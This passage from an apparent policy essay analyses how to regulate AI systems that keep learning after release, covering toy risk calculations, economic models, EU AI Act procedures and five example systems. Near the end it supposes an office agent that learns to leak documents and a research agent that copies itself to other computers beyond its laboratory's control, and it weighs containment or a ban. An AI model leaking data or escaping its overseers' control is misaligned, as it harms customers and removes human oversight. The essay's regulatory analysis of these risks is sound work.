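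| That abuse, and 5% evasion of both rules | Below 0.25% | 0.25–5.3% | Never | Above 5.3% |

A monitoring body could abuse its power as well. If the harm from this averaged 0.5, market release would remain the best choice up to about 0.3%. The effect is small because the invented harm figure is small, and a larger one might be appropriate for a body that read everyone's update logs.

### Economic models of cautious release

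A government can start with a strict rule and relax it later, but the calculation assumes that the decision is final. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 8%. The average is 4.05%, so a regulator who had to choose immediately would pick the laboratory, for an expected result of about 1.2. A regulator who could first find out which figure was right would choose market release at 0.1% and the laboratory at 8%, for an expected result of 4.7. Finding out first therefore raises the expected result by 3.5, minus any loss from the delay.

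Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this kind of waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology could make many industries more productive but might also prove dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster happens. Companies adopt it too fast when they don't bear all the harm. If harm grows in proportion to the benefits, a more promising technology can justify slower adoption. They find that applying the same rule to every industry generally isn't enough, which supports classifying systems by how people use them.

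However, deliberately testing a system is better than waiting to see whether it causes harm, because a regulator learns slowly from waiting. If 0.1% and 8% are yearly chances of harm, one year without harm lowers the probability that the system is the dangerous kind only from 50% to 48%. After ten years without harm, it is still about 30%. A system that has been learning all that time may also have become more dangerous, so its record is weaker evidence of safety than a frozen model's would be.

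In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider what should accompany such tests. In their model, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone to produce the best result for society. If testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. That supports monitored release if companies remain liable. But the condition that testing be cheap is harder to meet for systems that keep learning, because their testing never ends. Both models also deal only with people learning about a technology and leave out the case where the technology itself learns.

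### Who decides and who has to prove what

Legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit, because that is a political choice. A regulator with technical staff should decide which systems exceed that limit. Developers can make the first classification, since they know their systems best, but they have a reason to understate the risk.

The EU already divides some of this work between the European Commission and national authorities. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and any system whose provider built its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned how companies monitor models after release. The Commission can also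 evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Aguirre would require developers to prove that a powerful system is safe. In the EU, the burden of proof depends on compute. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider that wants an exemption has to produce evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can't cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption, which is sensible for a system that keeps learning because learning may remove them. Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designating a model as a systemic risk.

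How much proof to require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a system is either harmless or has a 2% chance of causing the harm in the earlier example. If it is harmless, monitoring it unnecessarily costs 2. If it is dangerous, market release gives −10 and monitored release gives 4, so failing to monitor it costs 14. Let c be the probability that it is harmless. Market release is the better choice only if

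2c > 14(1 − c),

which means that c must be above 87.5%. The developer should have to convince the regulator to about that standard. It is well short of certainty, which no developer of a general-purpose learner could provide.

If developers bear the burden of proof, a start-up may be unable to afford the evidence, and officials may refuse good products because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for an invention that never appeared. The regulator should therefore have to justify anything stricter than market release for narrow systems with bounded updates. The burden should move to the developer once a system can act independently across many kinds of work, or once its mistakes could be both widespread and permanent.

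### Appeals and reclassification

Companies need a way to challenge mistaken decisions. Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments for an exemption, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. After the Commission designates a model, the provider must wait six months to request a reassessment and must have new reasons. If the request fails, it can ask again six months later. That schedule suits a model that rarely changes, but it is too slow for one like Cursor's coding agent, which can change several times a day.

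A better procedure for systems that keep learning would be to freeze the disputed version, so that both sides are arguing about the same system. The company could keep supplying that version where that is safe, and outside experts would test it within weeks. People harmed by a system should also be able to ask for it to be put in a stricter class. The AI Act has a limited version of this, since its panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

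A system's classification should also expire. The Commission already requires a provider with an exemption to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The facts about a system that keeps learning change slightly every day, so the regulator should specify which changes count as substantial. Good candidates are new tools, a switch from separate to shared updates, and a large rise in the number of users. A safety framework published by METR (2025) similarly sets points during development and deployment that trigger either a light or a full evaluation, and it includes safety margins.

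The margin should reflect how much a system can learn between tests. If the limit is L, the system can gain up to g points a month, and tests are T months apart, the regulator should act when the score reaches

L − gT.

If the limit on a hacking test is 50%, and a system can gain up to 3 points a month and is tested every three months, the threshold is 41%, because the score could rise 9 points between tests. The formula offers little protection against a sudden jump, which is another reason to be stricter when updates are unbounded.

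Moving a system to a stricter class should be quick, and moving it back should require several good results in a row. However, if a company restores an earlier snapshot, the system could return to that version's class at once, provided the version is still safe for its present use. This would give companies a reason to keep snapshots.

### Five systems

The table below applies the tests to five typical systems. The tiers assume that the chatbot gives expert-level answers and that both agents match human experts across many tasks.

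| System | Compute added by learning | Aguirre's tier | Updates | People exposed | Undoing mistakes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Modest | RT-0 or RT-1 | Weights, shared, narrow | Many programmers | Easy in most cases | Market release |
| Chatbot with memory | None | RT-2 | Notes, separate for each user | Millions | Notes easy; effects of advice harder | Monitored release |
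| Locally retrained hospital tool | Tiny | RT-1 | Weights, separate for each hospital | Thousands of patients | Version easy; injuries often impossible | Approval and monitored release |
| Office agent | Large | RT-3 | Weights, shared | Many firms and their customers | Payments and leaks difficult | Monitored release of tested snapshots |
| Internal research agent | Possibly very large | RT-3 or RT-4 | Unbounded | Few users, perhaps everyone | Perhaps impossible | Reserved laboratory, or a ban |

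The code-completion tool shares its updates with many people, which would normally count against it. But it only suggests code, and a programmer can reject each suggestion. Occasional security flaws will get through, as they do with human programmers. General law is enough for a tool like this. If the developer lets it run commands, it should be reclassified as an agent.

The chatbot belongs under monitored release mainly because it is a capable general-purpose system with millions of users. Testers should load it with realistic memories and check whether it then flatters users more or refuses fewer requests. The regulator could test a sample of users' versions, with their consent, and require the company to let people read and delete what the chatbot remembers.

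The hospital tool shows that compute can be a poor measure of a system's risk. Suppose the tool has a billion parameters and retrains each month on 50 million tokens of scans and notes. Each retraining takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about ten million times less than a third of 10²⁵. Yet a retrained version that misses cancers could kill patients. The tool needs approval as a medical device, a fixed test before each local version goes into use, and a record of patients' results afterwards. A national regulator should compare results across hospitals, because each hospital may have too few cases to notice a problem.

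The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028, but a tool already on the market by then will come under them only if its design changes significantly, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Whether monthly retraining changes the design is debatable. A hospital could therefore keep retraining an older tool without coming under those rules, although medical-device law would still apply.

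The office agent reads email, pays invoices and updates its weights from its work for every customer. If it learned at one firm that sending files to outside addresses gets jobs done faster, it could start leaking documents at all of them. Under the EU's rule, the firm in the 556-day example might run an agent like this for a year and a half before counting as a provider. The firm should have to register before the agent starts learning. The developer should release tested snapshots to a few customers first and then more widely, and keep the version that is still learning away from their accounts. If the developer insisted on sending every update straight to every customer, the agent would belong in a reserved laboratory until someone could forecast its behaviour.

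The research agent has no customers, can change itself without a fixed limit, and works on improving AI. Keeping it in-house does not necessarily put it outside the AI Act, as Andrš (2026) also warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Even so, a company should not be able to run this agent on its own authority. A reserved laboratory could run it without an internet connection and stop it for tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that the project's board set firm limits on what automated researchers may do, and that oversight increase as they speed up the work. Aguirre would go further and ban systems that can improve themselves autonomously. A ban is better for an agent that can choose its own training and copy itself to other computers, because a laboratory might be unable to restore an earlier version once a copy had left. The laboratory could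 still run an agent that proposes changes and has to wait for people to test them.
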